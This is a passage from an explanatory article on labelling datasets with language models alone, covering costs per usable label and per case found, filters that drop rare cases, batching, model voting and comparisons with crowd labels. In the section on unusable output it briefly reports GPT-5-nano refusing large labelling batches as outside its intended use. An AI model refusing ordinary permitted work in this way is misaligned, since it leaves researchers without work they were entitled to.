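# Labelling datasets with language models alone: costs, coverage bias, lost rare cases and reproducibility

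## What it means to label a dataset without people

Data annotation means adding information to raw data, such as text, images or video, for later use. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides it into three kinds: labelling (naming the species of a plant in a photo), evaluation (scoring an essay against a rubric) and production (writing a caption for a video). Specialists, research assistants and crowd workers paid by the batch have traditionally done this work. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it. In fully automated annotation, an LLM assigns every label in a dataset and no person checks or corrects them. This is usually far cheaper than human labelling, but some items may never get a label, rare and important cases may get the label of ordinary ones, and the same procedure may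 give different labels a year later.

Researchers use labels to train classifiers, smaller programs that learn to reproduce the labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares TikTok hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with others trained on up to 24,774 LLM labels. Researchers also use labels to test systems. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as a judge to sort texts into hate, non-hate and not applicable. A third use is counting. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to rate conversations with Claude in order to estimate how often they could distort a user's picture of reality. The same labelling mistake affects the results differently depending on the purpose. If an LLM marks too many texts as hateful, a classifier trained on its labels will tend to flag too much, a test will give the wrong score, and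 a count will be too high.

An LLM can label a dataset with little more than written instructions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives an example from education, in which a scripted chatbot asks students about their study goals for the week and an LLM scores how specific each goal is, as 0, 1 or 2. The instructions go into the system prompt, the part of the input that sets the model's general behaviour. They describe the task, define each score and may include a few scored examples. The student's conversation goes into the user prompt. The model then computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and builds its answer from likely ones, so the label it produces is a likely continuation of the text and may not be the true one.

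Unless the prompt specifies a format, a model may answer "two" or write a paragraph that ends in a score. Neither is easy to put in a spreadsheet, so researchers ask for structured output, a fixed format that here holds one whole number from 0 to 2 and, optionally, a field for the reasoning. They can also choose how many items to send at once. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) sent eight models between 1 and 1,000 tweets per request and asked for a list of labels in the same order. Six of the eight lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per request.

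Most of the difficulty is in writing the instructions. With a short first prompt, the model in Fang and colleagues' example matched the experts on three of ten conversations and scored the other seven one point too high. Its written reasoning for one of the seven was based on the goal being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities from being specific. Several rounds of rewriting the prompt raised agreement with the experts from 0.222 to 0.894 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The rewriting depended on having the expert scores. All ten initial answers were valid numbers in the right format, so a project with no human labels would have had little reason to doubt them.

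### Six ways of using a model

"Using an LLM for annotation" can mean anything from giving human annotators a second opinion to replacing them entirely. Imran and Zaman (2026) distinguish six workflows in *OLAF*, a framework for annotation in software engineering research. In each, they treat the model as a measuring instrument that needs testing before anyone relies on its readings.

| Workflow | What the model does | Human role | Main risk |
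|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Labels first; people check the uncertain labels | High | Misleading confidence scores; bias in which labels people review |
| Model-in-the-loop | Proposes labels or feedback for people or other models to review | Moderate | Reviewers anchor on the proposal; prompt drift; errors compound |
| Verifier-in-the-loop | A separate model scores each LLM label before human review | Moderate | Bias in the verifier; reliance on a small set of trusted labels and on the quality of explanations |
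| Pre-screening filter | Discards irrelevant items before people annotate the rest | High | Coverage bias; missing rare but important samples |
| LLM as judge | Grades generated outputs against a rubric | Low | Biased evaluation; rubric drift; verdicts that are hard to interpret |
| LLM as annotator | Assigns all the labels | None | Loss of reproducibility through hidden drift and version changes |

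The "high" in the filter's row needs qualifying, because the people in that workflow mostly work on what the filter kept. In a worked example on the OLAF website, an LLM decides whether each post from online programming communities shows an emotion related to learning and whether its writer is a beginner. The procedure excludes posts that don't meet both criteria, and reviewers then check a random sample of the rest. They can therefore find posts that the filter wrongly kept, but not those it wrongly excluded.

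A project can close part of this gap by having people check a sample of the records the model rejected. For the literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 kept 178 of 2,245 records. Two of the authors then screened those 178 and a sample of the rejected records, 385 in total, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

OLAF links coverage bias and missed rare samples to the filter, and loss of reproducibility to the fully automated annotator. Large projects often use both because running an expensive model over everything costs too much, so this division makes more sense for projects that use one or the other. Sharma and colleagues began with 1,499,397 conversations from one week of December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5,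 then rated the severity of several patterns in those conversations. To protect privacy, nobody read the raw conversations in this dataset; the human ratings used to validate the larger model came from 50 other conversations.

Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, built a similar chain to find YouTube commenters who regretted a COVID-19 vaccination, their own or someone else's. A filtering model kept 243,547 of 600,000 comments as relevant to vaccines, and a fine-tuned LLM labelled those and found 2,727 expressions of regret. The headline rate of 1.1% is a share of the comments that passed the filter. The rate would be about 0.45% of all 600,000, so the filter affects the reported rate even if it makes no mistakes.

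Running the two models in sequence makes the risks worse than those in either row of the table. The labeller cannot recover anything the filter dropped. Reproducibility also depends on both models. If a provider updates the filter, the labeller receives different items, and the final dataset changes even if the labeller stays the same.

### The basic measures

Measuring any of these losses requires comparing the model's labels with a reference, usually a human reference label that researchers treat as correct. Harvey and colleagues distinguish "gold" labels, which often come from experts, from "silver" labels, which combine several annotators' labels, for example by majority vote. Stanley and colleagues used a majority vote for their benchmark of 2,000 comments, with one Republican, one Democrat and one Independent rating each comment. Both kinds of label can be wrong. Harvey and colleagues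 point out that annotators can agree with each other while all misreading the concept in the same way.

Take 1,000 items, of which 20 are true cases according to the reference labels, and suppose an LLM produces these results:

| | LLM marks as a case | LLM marks as not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not a case | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that truly belong to the class of interest, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of true cases that the labeller finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of items marked as cases that really are cases, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The five true cases that the LLM marked as ordinary are false negatives. Accuracy, the share of all items with the right label, is 98.5%, but a labeller that marked every item as ordinary would still reach 98%. Accuracy therefore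 suits balanced datasets, as Fang and colleagues note, but is of very little use for judging how well a rare class has been labelled.

A classifier can find most of the conversations in a category and still greatly overcount them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorts conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into asking, doing and expressing. Measured against human labels, its classifier had a recall of 0.78 for "expressing" but a precision of only 0.35. The conversations it wrongly included often mixed a personal disclosure with a practical request. As a result, it put about 2.2 times as many conversations in the category as the human labels did (0.78 / 0.35). That might be acceptable for finding examples to read, but the raw count could not be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

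Recall also depends on who supplies the reference labels. Sharma and colleagues report that their filter dropped about 12% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the patterns they studied, a recall of about 88%. But those ratings came from the larger Claude model rather than from people. The calculation leaves out conversations that both models misjudge, so recall against human labels could well be lower.

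### Four places to lose an item

Suppose a woman comments under a news video that she has had chest pains since the spring and should never have let her employer talk her into it. She means her vaccination but does not name it. A project like that of Stanley and colleagues can lose her comment at four points: nobody collects it, the filter discards it, the labeller returns no usable answer, or it returns the wrong label.

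The first step is collecting the data. Stanley and colleagues took comments from the channels of three American news networks and from selected influencers, then used a keyword search to cut the news comments from about 80 million to 1.37 million. If the woman posts elsewhere or uses none of the keywords, her comment never enters the dataset, and no later check of the dataset will find it. A model can also cause such losses. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*, Mohammed, Adams and colleagues (2026) have an LLM judge videos by their metadata before download, so the rejected videos are not in the dataset to be re-examined.

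If the comment is collected, it must then pass the filter. Stanley and colleagues set a generous acceptance threshold of 0.01, and their filter still removed more than 356,000 comments. Most of these presumably had nothing to do with vaccines, but comments that only hint at the subject might have been removed too. Tests of the finished pipeline often ignore the discarded material, even though it is still stored. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026), a study of workforce disruption at companies, used a screen that excluded 1,662,177 text excerpts and kept 173,273, with an estimated recall of about 0.73. The study's separate validation by company and year covers only the excerpts that passed the screen, so it could produce a good result even if the screen had removed about a quarter of the relevant material.

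The labeller may also return output that a program cannot use. It may refuse, break the required format, or invent a label that is not on the list, as happened 124 times in one part of *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*. Pipal and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano sometimes refused large batches because it treated the request as outside its intended use. Such failures are easy to count because each one produces an error, but a low total can be misleading if the failures are concentrated in one kind of item. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a Llama model classify 200 prompts by topic and other attributes, and got valid output for 192. Coverage, the share of the intended dataset that ends up with a usable label, was therefore 96%. All eight failures were self-harm prompts marked "harmful", which are among the most important items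 to keep in a safety dataset.

Finally, the labeller may give a correctly formatted answer that is wrong. Often the wrong answer is a default label such as "No", "Neutral" or "Other". In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a test on Bengali social media posts, LLMs missed on average 79.9% of the 46 posts that people had marked as hateful. A false "No" looks the same as a correct one. Comparing several labellers can expose such errors, but only where the labellers disagree. Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, used a keyword search and two LLMs to find the papers about LLMs among 1,918 conference papers, and settled all 171 disagreements by hand. They acknowledge that all three methods may have missed the same paper.

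A true case has to survive every step to reach the finished dataset, so the losses compound. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that collection reaches 90% of the true cases, the filter keeps 88% of those, the labeller gives a usable answer for 96% of the remainder, and it recognises 80% of the cases it answers. The finished dataset then contains about 61 of every 100 true cases, while a test of the labeller alone would show a recall of 80%.

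In datasets of harmful content, medical findings or safety failures, the rare class is usually the reason for building the dataset, and missing a single item may mean missing a person in danger or leaving a fault unrepaired. A low rate can also amount to many cases. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

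## What automation saves, and how to count it

Much of the interest in replacing human labellers goes back to *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The researchers gave 6,183 tweets and news articles, with the same instructions, to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, judged against the labels of trained research assistants. It cost less than $0.003 a label, about a thirtieth of what the crowd workers cost.

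Labels have become even cheaper. In 2026, Pipal and colleagues produced 963,151 labels for tweets from the same research group's data for about $152, or 0.016 cents each. But researchers usually need labels they can use, or need to find certain cases, and the cost per usable label or per case found is a separate figure.

### Three prices

The price per label is the bill divided by the number of items sent to the labeller. The price per usable label is the same bill divided by the number of items that end up with a usable label, which makes it the price per label divided by coverage. The price per true case found is the bill divided by the number of true cases that the labeller marks as such. Labelling N items at a price of c each costs N × c. If the prevalence is p and the recall is r, the labeller finds N × p × r true cases, so:

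price per true case found = c / (p × r)

If c = $0.003 and recall is 80%, with unanswered items counted as missed, each true case found costs $0.003 / (0.1 × 0.8), or just under 4 cents, at 10% prevalence and $3.75 at 0.1% prevalence. Crowd workers with the same recall, at 9 cents a label, would cost $1.13 and $112.50 per case, so the model is 30 times cheaper at either prevalence. That ratio depends on equal recall, however. The LLMs in the Bengali test described earlier missed about 80% of the hateful posts. At 20% recall, the model would cost $15 per case at 0.1% prevalence, making it only 7.5 times cheaper than crowd workers who find 80%.

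Human labelling can cost much more per usable label than per label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), people and LLMs decided whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Crowd labels cost $40.98 per 100, but Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Labels from local students cost $68.75 per 100, which made them cheaper than the crowd's usable labels.

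The gap between the cost per label and the cost per usable label is usually smaller for LLMs, though it isn't always negligible. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had models read descriptions of bioassays (laboratory tests of how a substance affects a biological system) and name the type of test. The commercial models cost $3 to $9 per 1,000 records. In a second task, naming the detection method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unusable output for 34 of 308 records, so its cost rose from 0.87 cents per label to 0.98 cents per usable label.

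Their published totals for the first task are detailed enough to work out all three prices. The last column below covers tests on whole organisms, which made up 53 of the 1,097 records.

| Model | Per label | Per usable label | Per organism-based test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 cents | 0.85 cents | about 20 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 cents | 0.52 cents | about 12 cents |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.32 cents | 0.32 cents | about 7 cents |

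The figure for Claude could be somewhat higher, because the recall figures leave out its 29 unusable answers, some of which may have been for organism-based tests. None of these three models found any of the six tissue-based tests, so the price per case found is infinite. This may reflect errors in the reference labels more than failures by the models. In seven of the eight records in the two rarest classes, a more carefully checked database disagreed with the reference, and the LLMs agreed with that database.

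### Choosing a model

The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice between a model and a person. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of labelling German restaurant reviews by aspect (such as food or service) and sentiment. Crowd workers cost £0.41 a sentence for three people's answers. Assuming about 10,000 tokens per sentence, the researchers estimated at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted model (one run on the project's own or rented hardware) and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model. GPT-5.2 Pro would therefore cost about 144 times as much as the self-hosted model, but only about a third less than crowd workers at $1.30 to the pound.

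The cheap labels were about as good as the crowd's. Donhauser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on each set of labels and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, here out of 100. On aspect and sentiment alone, the model scored 84.9 with LLM labels, 85.6 with crowd labels and 86.4 with expert labels. When it also had to mark the exact words that named the aspect, the scores were 66.2, 65.5 and 71.5, in the same order. The LLM labels came from Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The study gives only a price for GPT-5.2 Pro, so we don't know whether its labels would be worth 144 times as much.

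Van Weesep and colleagues also found little difference in quality between open and commercial models. But self-hosting can cost more than using a commercial service, because a rented graphics processor costs the same per hour however slowly it works. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), a self-hosted Qwen model took about 38 hours to label 64 texts, at a cost of ¥50.61. DeepSeek's R1, which the researchers used through the provider's API, labelled the same texts better in half an hour or less, for ¥0.66.

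Savings also shrink when the items are large. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) puts the cost of labelling a video at 34% to 51% of the human price with commercial models and 6.8% with local ones. In the study, models took over 27% to 85% of the human work, depending on the type of content problem, and people did the rest. The reported saving with local models was 25% to 79%. Those savings are consistent with counting the model's cost only for the videos it takes over. If a model has to process every video before anyone knows which ones it can handle, a commercial model that costs 34% of the human price and takes over 27% of the human work loses money.

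### Paying for reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for those tokens. When the answer is a single label, the reasoning can make up nearly all of the cost. Its median share was 94.7% across the reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026).

The extra accuracy is often small. In the Mandarin study, R1 cost about eight times as much as V3, DeepSeek's model without reasoning. R1's agreement with the human raters was 0.043 higher on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha. The difference in cost was a negligible ¥0.58 for 64 texts, but it would be about ¥9,000 for a million texts of that length.

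Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, tested the same question at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where a model checked product images against 11 rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 68.0% of 1,405 test images right without reasoning and 69.3% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The difference was small because reasoning corrected the answers for about 11% of the images but introduced errors in about 10%. At least one of the two modes was right on 79.1% of the images.

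Using reasoning only where it helps would therefore save money. Lyu and colleagues trained a small program to predict how likely each mode was to be right for each image, and to choose reasoning only if the expected gain justified the tokens. The full system saved 66% of the reasoning cost and reached 82.8% accuracy, but it sent 21.7% of the images to people and counted all of those as correct. A version without human review saved 56% and reached only 69.5%. Full automation therefore reduced the cost and left accuracy roughly unchanged. The method also needed 6,550 human-labelled images for training.

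### Several items per request

Every request has to repeat the instructions, which are often much longer than the item to be labelled. Pipal and colleagues' prompt for labelling four variables was about 2,300 tokens long. If a tweet takes 50 tokens, sending one per request uses 2,350 input tokens per tweet. Sending 25 per request cuts this to 142, because the tweets share one copy of the instructions, and achieves most of the possible saving. Sending 100 per request cuts it to 73.

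Researchers can also ask for several variables in one request. Labelling 100,000 tweets on four variables takes 400,000 requests if each request covers one tweet and one variable, but 4,000 if each covers 25 tweets and all four variables. Pipal and colleagues estimate that this would cut the cost of using a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

The batching test described earlier used 3,962 tweets that research assistants had labelled for relevance, stance, topic and whether the tweet presented content moderation as a problem or a solution. Batches of 25 to 100, which most models handled well, cut token costs by over 80%. With batches of 250 or more, the models' results diverged. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 percentage points at any batch size, and the Google and Alibaba models lost three or four points by the time batches reached 1,000. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to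 36 points and often returned lists that a program couldn't read.

Adding variables to a request reduced accuracy more than adding tweets did. With up to ten variables per request, accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. To test whether prompt length caused the drop, the researchers padded the four-variable prompt with background text until it was as long as the 25-variable one. Accuracy stayed at the four-variable level, so the drop came from handling many definitions at once.

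These results are for short English tweets and mostly concern overall accuracy. Only 35 of the 783 tweets with a stance label were in the "in favour" class. A model could miss a third of those when labelling in large batches, and its stance accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points. A project looking for rare cases should test batching on those cases before relying on it.

### Votes among several models

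Some projects spend part of the saving on extra labels for each item, sometimes seven in total. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but the project has to pay for three labels per item.

CaMVo, short for Cost-aware Majority Voting, is an attempt to get the benefit of a vote without always paying for all the voters. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Cost-Aware LLM-Based Online Dataset Annotation*, designed it to work without any human labels. For each item, it goes through these steps:

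1. A small model turns the text into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content.
2. From earlier items with similar content, the algorithm estimates how often each LLM agrees with the final vote, and subtracts a margin where it has little experience.
3. It converts each estimate into a cautious probability that the LLM will be right on this item.
4. It calculates how likely each possible group of LLMs is to produce a correct weighted vote, and picks the cheapest group above a threshold that the user has set. If no group qualifies, it uses all of them.
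5. The chosen LLMs label the item, and votes from LLMs with a better record and a higher estimate for this item count for more.
6. The algorithm records which LLMs agreed with the result. If it used only one, it records nothing, since a lone voter always agrees with itself.

CaMVo mostly uses large, expensive groups of LLMs early on, then moves to smaller ones as its estimates settle. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, a vote among all seven LLMs was 88.2% accurate and cost $9.14 per million input tokens, while CaMVo was 88.3% accurate and cost $5.66. On 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, CaMVo cut the price from $6.29 to $2.83 and lost less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

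CaMVo looks less impressive, though, when compared with a single model instead of a full vote. On the film reviews, CaMVo was 95.45% accurate, and o3-mini alone was 95.40% accurate at $1.10. GPT-4o alone beat the full vote. Elumar and colleagues explain that the method assumes independent errors, and that LLMs' errors can be strongly correlated. CaMVo also learns from the vote rather than from correct labels, so if most of the models share a mistake, it will treat the one that got the answer right as unreliable. The prices also leave out output tokens, which can make up most of the bill for reasoning models such as o3-mini and o1-mini. The best argument for voting is that a project without human labels doesn't know which single model to trust, but a small labelled sample would often answer that question for less money.

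### When there are billions of items

Even a tiny price per text adds up to a large sum at the scale of the web. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a language model only on texts suitable for American elementary schools, drawn from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge each text's school level with several prompts and took a vote, which cost $0.0066 per text in total. Labelling all 6.95 billion texts in FineWeb-Edu this way would have cost about $46 million. Using only the cheapest set of prompts, at $0.0014 per text, would still have cost nearly $10 million.

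The usual approach is to have the LLM label a sample, train a small classifier on those labels, and let the classifier label the rest. Li and colleagues did this with FastText, a simple and fast classifier. They then ran ModernBERT, which costs about 50 times as much, on the roughly 266 million texts that remained.

A small classifier trained on an LLM's labels can perform almost as well as the LLM. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, repeated 14 labelling tasks from published social science. One dataset had 6.2 million tweets with four labels each, and labelling them all with GPT-4 would have cost nearly $9,000. They had GPT-4 label 1,000 texts per task and trained small classifiers on those labels. The median F1 gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.006 between these classifiers and GPT-4, and 0.039 between them and classifiers trained on human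 labels. Performance depended on the choice of classifier, with a median F1 of 0.59 for BERT and 0.42 for RoBERTa, a closely related model.

The classifiers also showed a pattern of errors similar to GPT-4's. GPT-4 found many true cases but also marked many false ones, with a median recall of 0.80 and precision of 0.51. BERT trained on GPT-4's labels had similar recall (0.74) and precision (0.50), while BERT trained on human labels had lower recall (0.54) and higher precision (0.71). Pangakis and Wolken warn that a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels would magnify GPT-4's biases.

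Rare classes limit the saving. At 0.1% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 texts contains one true case on average, and no classifier will learn much from that. Finding 100 true cases at 80% recall means labelling 125,000 texts. The saving also depends on how many misses a project can accept. In tests on texts of known school level, Li and colleagues' whole procedure kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable ones, because they had designed it to let in almost nothing too advanced. Losing that many is fine when there are billions of texts to choose from, but it would be disastrous in a search for reports of a dangerous side effect.

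### What price comparisons leave out

Most published comparisons set a model's API fees against human wages. For example, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gives $0.001 a label for the model and $0.083 for people, excluding design work on both sides. Leaving out design work is reasonable there because the people and the model used the same guidelines, but it's less reasonable when the model needs a good deal of extra preparation. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used GPT-5 to classify nearly 144,000 lines of text in two passes. According to Hartmann, the API fees were $104, but writing prompts that anticipated difficult cases also took considerable effort. In the Mandarin study, labelling all 414 texts cost under ¥5 and took about three hours, but the whole workflow took 24 hours, against an estimated 69 by hand. That is a 65% saving in time, much smaller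 than the fees alone would suggest.

Preparation is mostly a fixed cost, so it matters most in small projects. Automation breaks even when the number of items equals the extra fixed cost divided by the difference between the human and machine prices per label. If writing and testing a prompt costs $500 more than briefing human labellers, and the prices are 9 cents and 0.3 cents, the break-even point is about 5,750 items. Halving the machine's price lowers it only to about 5,650. Below a few thousand items, getting a prompt to work sooner therefore helps much more than using a cheaper model. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly warns that below 1,000 lines, setting up its combination of people and models may take more time than it saves.

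The estimated cost of human labelling also needs checking. The song lyric study puts the cost of labelling about 42,000 lines by hand at A$87,500, against less than A$75 in API fees. But at its stated rates of 120 lines an hour and A$25 an hour, the work would cost A$8,750. Unless the higher figure assumes that ten people label every line, the saving is about a hundredfold rather than a thousandfold.

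Checking the labels also costs money. Pangakis and Wolken compared GPT-4's labels with human labels on 250 texts per task before they used it, and tested the classifiers on another 1,000. At Hartmann's crowd price of $93.33 per 100 usable labels, 250 reference labels would cost about $233, more than twice the API bill for those 144,000 lines. Skipping this step makes a project look cheaper, but the team then doesn't know its recall and can't work out its price per true case.

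Unusable answers lead to retries. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), a study of software that marks private information in text, allowed one model four retries, so a difficult passage could take five requests. The study's estimate of the cost of training its small tagger leaves out annotation, data preparation and the experiments needed to find a good design. The paper discloses these omissions, but anyone who quotes the figure alone will badly underestimate the cost of building such a tagger. Hartmann objects more generally that AI companies sell their services at a loss, so today's fees are a poor measure of what labelling really costs, even before counting its effect on the environment.

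The largest omission is usually the cost of errors. Suppose a million posts contain 1,000 true cases. One model costs $1,000 and finds 700 of them, and another costs $4,000 and finds 800. The cheaper model costs $1.43 per true case found, against $5 for the other. But the extra 100 cases cost $3,000, or $30 each, so if missing a case does more than $30 of harm, the more expensive model is the better buy. False alarms add to the cost. If the more expensive model also wrongly marks 1% of the ordinary posts, it produces almost 10,000 false cases along with its 800 true ones. Having crowd workers check all the marked posts at 9 cents each would cost about $970, nearly a quarter of the model's $4,000 bill.

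## Whether more labels make up for worse ones

The economic case for full automation rests on three claims: LLM labels are about as good as the human labels a project can afford, they cost far less, and individual mistakes matter less as the number of labels grows. If all three hold, a project can buy many more labels and get a better dataset for the money. The prices in the previous section mostly support the claim about cost. The claims about quality and quantity are harder to judge because they depend on the task and on what the labels are for.

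### How good the labels are

*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) also tested GPT-4, repeating 27 labelling tasks from 11 social science datasets. The datasets were password-protected, so GPT-4 had probably not seen the answers in training. Its median F1 was 0.71, but its precision or recall fell below 0.5 on nine of the tasks. On two tasks that used the same collection of political speeches, GPT-4 scored 0.26 and 0.81. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another, even when the texts are the same.

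Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but their results are still uneven. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online conflict over AI, tried LLMs on several labelling tasks. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.72 on whether a Reddit post was toxic. The three human annotators had agreed with one another at 0.69 on the more heated half of the sample, before they discussed their disagreements. On whether a post described an action against AI systems, such as blocking their web crawlers, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.87, while five models from other companies reached at most 0.59 with the same prompt.

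The models did much worse at finding faults in the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI companies' crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three people checked 322 documents for invented or misused programming functions, false claims and broken logic, and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92. Six language models given the same criteria agreed with them less, with kappas between 0.16 and 0.57, so Zhang and colleagues kept the human labels. The models may have passed so much of the output because the prose reads fluently and the code can be valid in form.

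The reference labels are sometimes worse than the models', as with the rare types of bioassay in the previous section and some more common types. For at least three assays of the more common types, none of the seven models that van Weesep and colleagues tested gave the reference label, and their most common answer matched the second database.

### Twenty-six thousand LLM labels against 3,800 human ones

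The best evidence for buying labels in bulk comes from the TikTok study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. It started with 277,902 German comments from the accounts of six political parties, which an LLM filter reduced to 25,974 about immigration. The task was to decide whether a comment was hostile to immigrants rather than critical of immigration policy.

Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the comments. Of these, 1,200 were labelled by three to six workers each, and the majority label served as the reference for testing. The other 3,800 got one label each and were used for training. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open model, labelled all 25,974 comments using the same guidelines. The human training labels cost $316, and GPT-5.2's labels $28.

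The researchers compared seven ways of assembling a training set. Four used at most 530 labels, from people or an LLM, for comments chosen at random or by active learning, which uses the classifier to select the comments likely to improve it most. The other three used, respectively, 3,800 human labels, 3,800 LLM labels for the same comments, and 24,774 LLM labels. The researchers trained four small language models on each set, with ten random starting points, and tested them against the human majority labels. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and for other comments. Qwen's costs are what renting the hardware would have cost.

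| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.732 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| 3,800 Qwen3.5 | about $11 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.710 |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | about $73 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.735 |

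GPT-5.2's labels produced a better classifier than human labels in three cases out of four, at about a tenth of the cost. The exception was german-bert, which did best with human labels and got worse as the number of GPT-5.2 labels increased from 3,800 to 24,774. The reason for the drop isn't obvious, since additional labels from Qwen improved the same classifier. Small sets of human labels were not a good alternative. The 530 selected by active learning cost $44 and gave scores of 0.70 to 0.71, and no selection method reliably beat random choice.

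The number of labels contributed little to this result. GPT-5.2's labels were already about as good as the human ones at equal numbers, and buying six and a half times as many raised the average score by only 0.011. Qwen is a better test of whether more labels make up for worse ones, and here they did. Its 3,800 labels gave a worse classifier than the human labels in all four cases, by about 0.02 on average, but its 24,774 labels brought the average up to the human level.

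The human labels in this comparison were fairly weak, though. Only one worker labelled each training comment, and in the main round the most lenient worker marked 16% of comments as hostile while the strictest marked 37%. The majority label from several workers was more reliable. An outside expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the majority on 88% and with Qwen on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen, Qwen marked the comment as hostile and the expert didn't. The study therefore shows that LLM labels can compete with single crowd labels. A training set with three labels per comment would have cost about three times as much, and might have produced better classifiers than any in the table.

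### One question or two

The wording of the task also mattered. In a pilot, the researchers asked people whether a comment was anti-immigrant, but agreement was so poor (a kappa of 0.175) that they split the question in two. Workers first decided whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

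Asking two questions instead of one also helped GPT-5.2. People marked 22.8% of the 5,000 human-labelled comments as hostile, while GPT-5.2 marked 28.1% with two questions and 40.0% with one. The one-question figure may be higher partly because that prompt's definition also counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant.

The researchers conclude that only the two-question prompt makes LLM labels better value than human ones. Their results at 3,800 labels support this, since all four classifiers scored lower with one-question labels (0.703 to 0.710) than with human labels. But with 24,774 one-question labels, the classifiers scored 0.739 to 0.751, which is better than with human labels for three of them and practically equal for the fourth. Measured by macro-F1, the extra labels made up for most of the damage from the worse prompt. These classifiers still flagged too many comments,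 raising roughly three false alarms for every hostile comment they missed, compared with about two for classifiers trained on human labels or on the two-question labels.

### A less favourable case

*The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on media bias, with older and smaller models. Three open LLMs voted on whether each of 48,330 news sentences used slanted wording. The researchers trained one classifier on about 34,000 of these labels and another on about 3,000 expert labels from the BABE dataset. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

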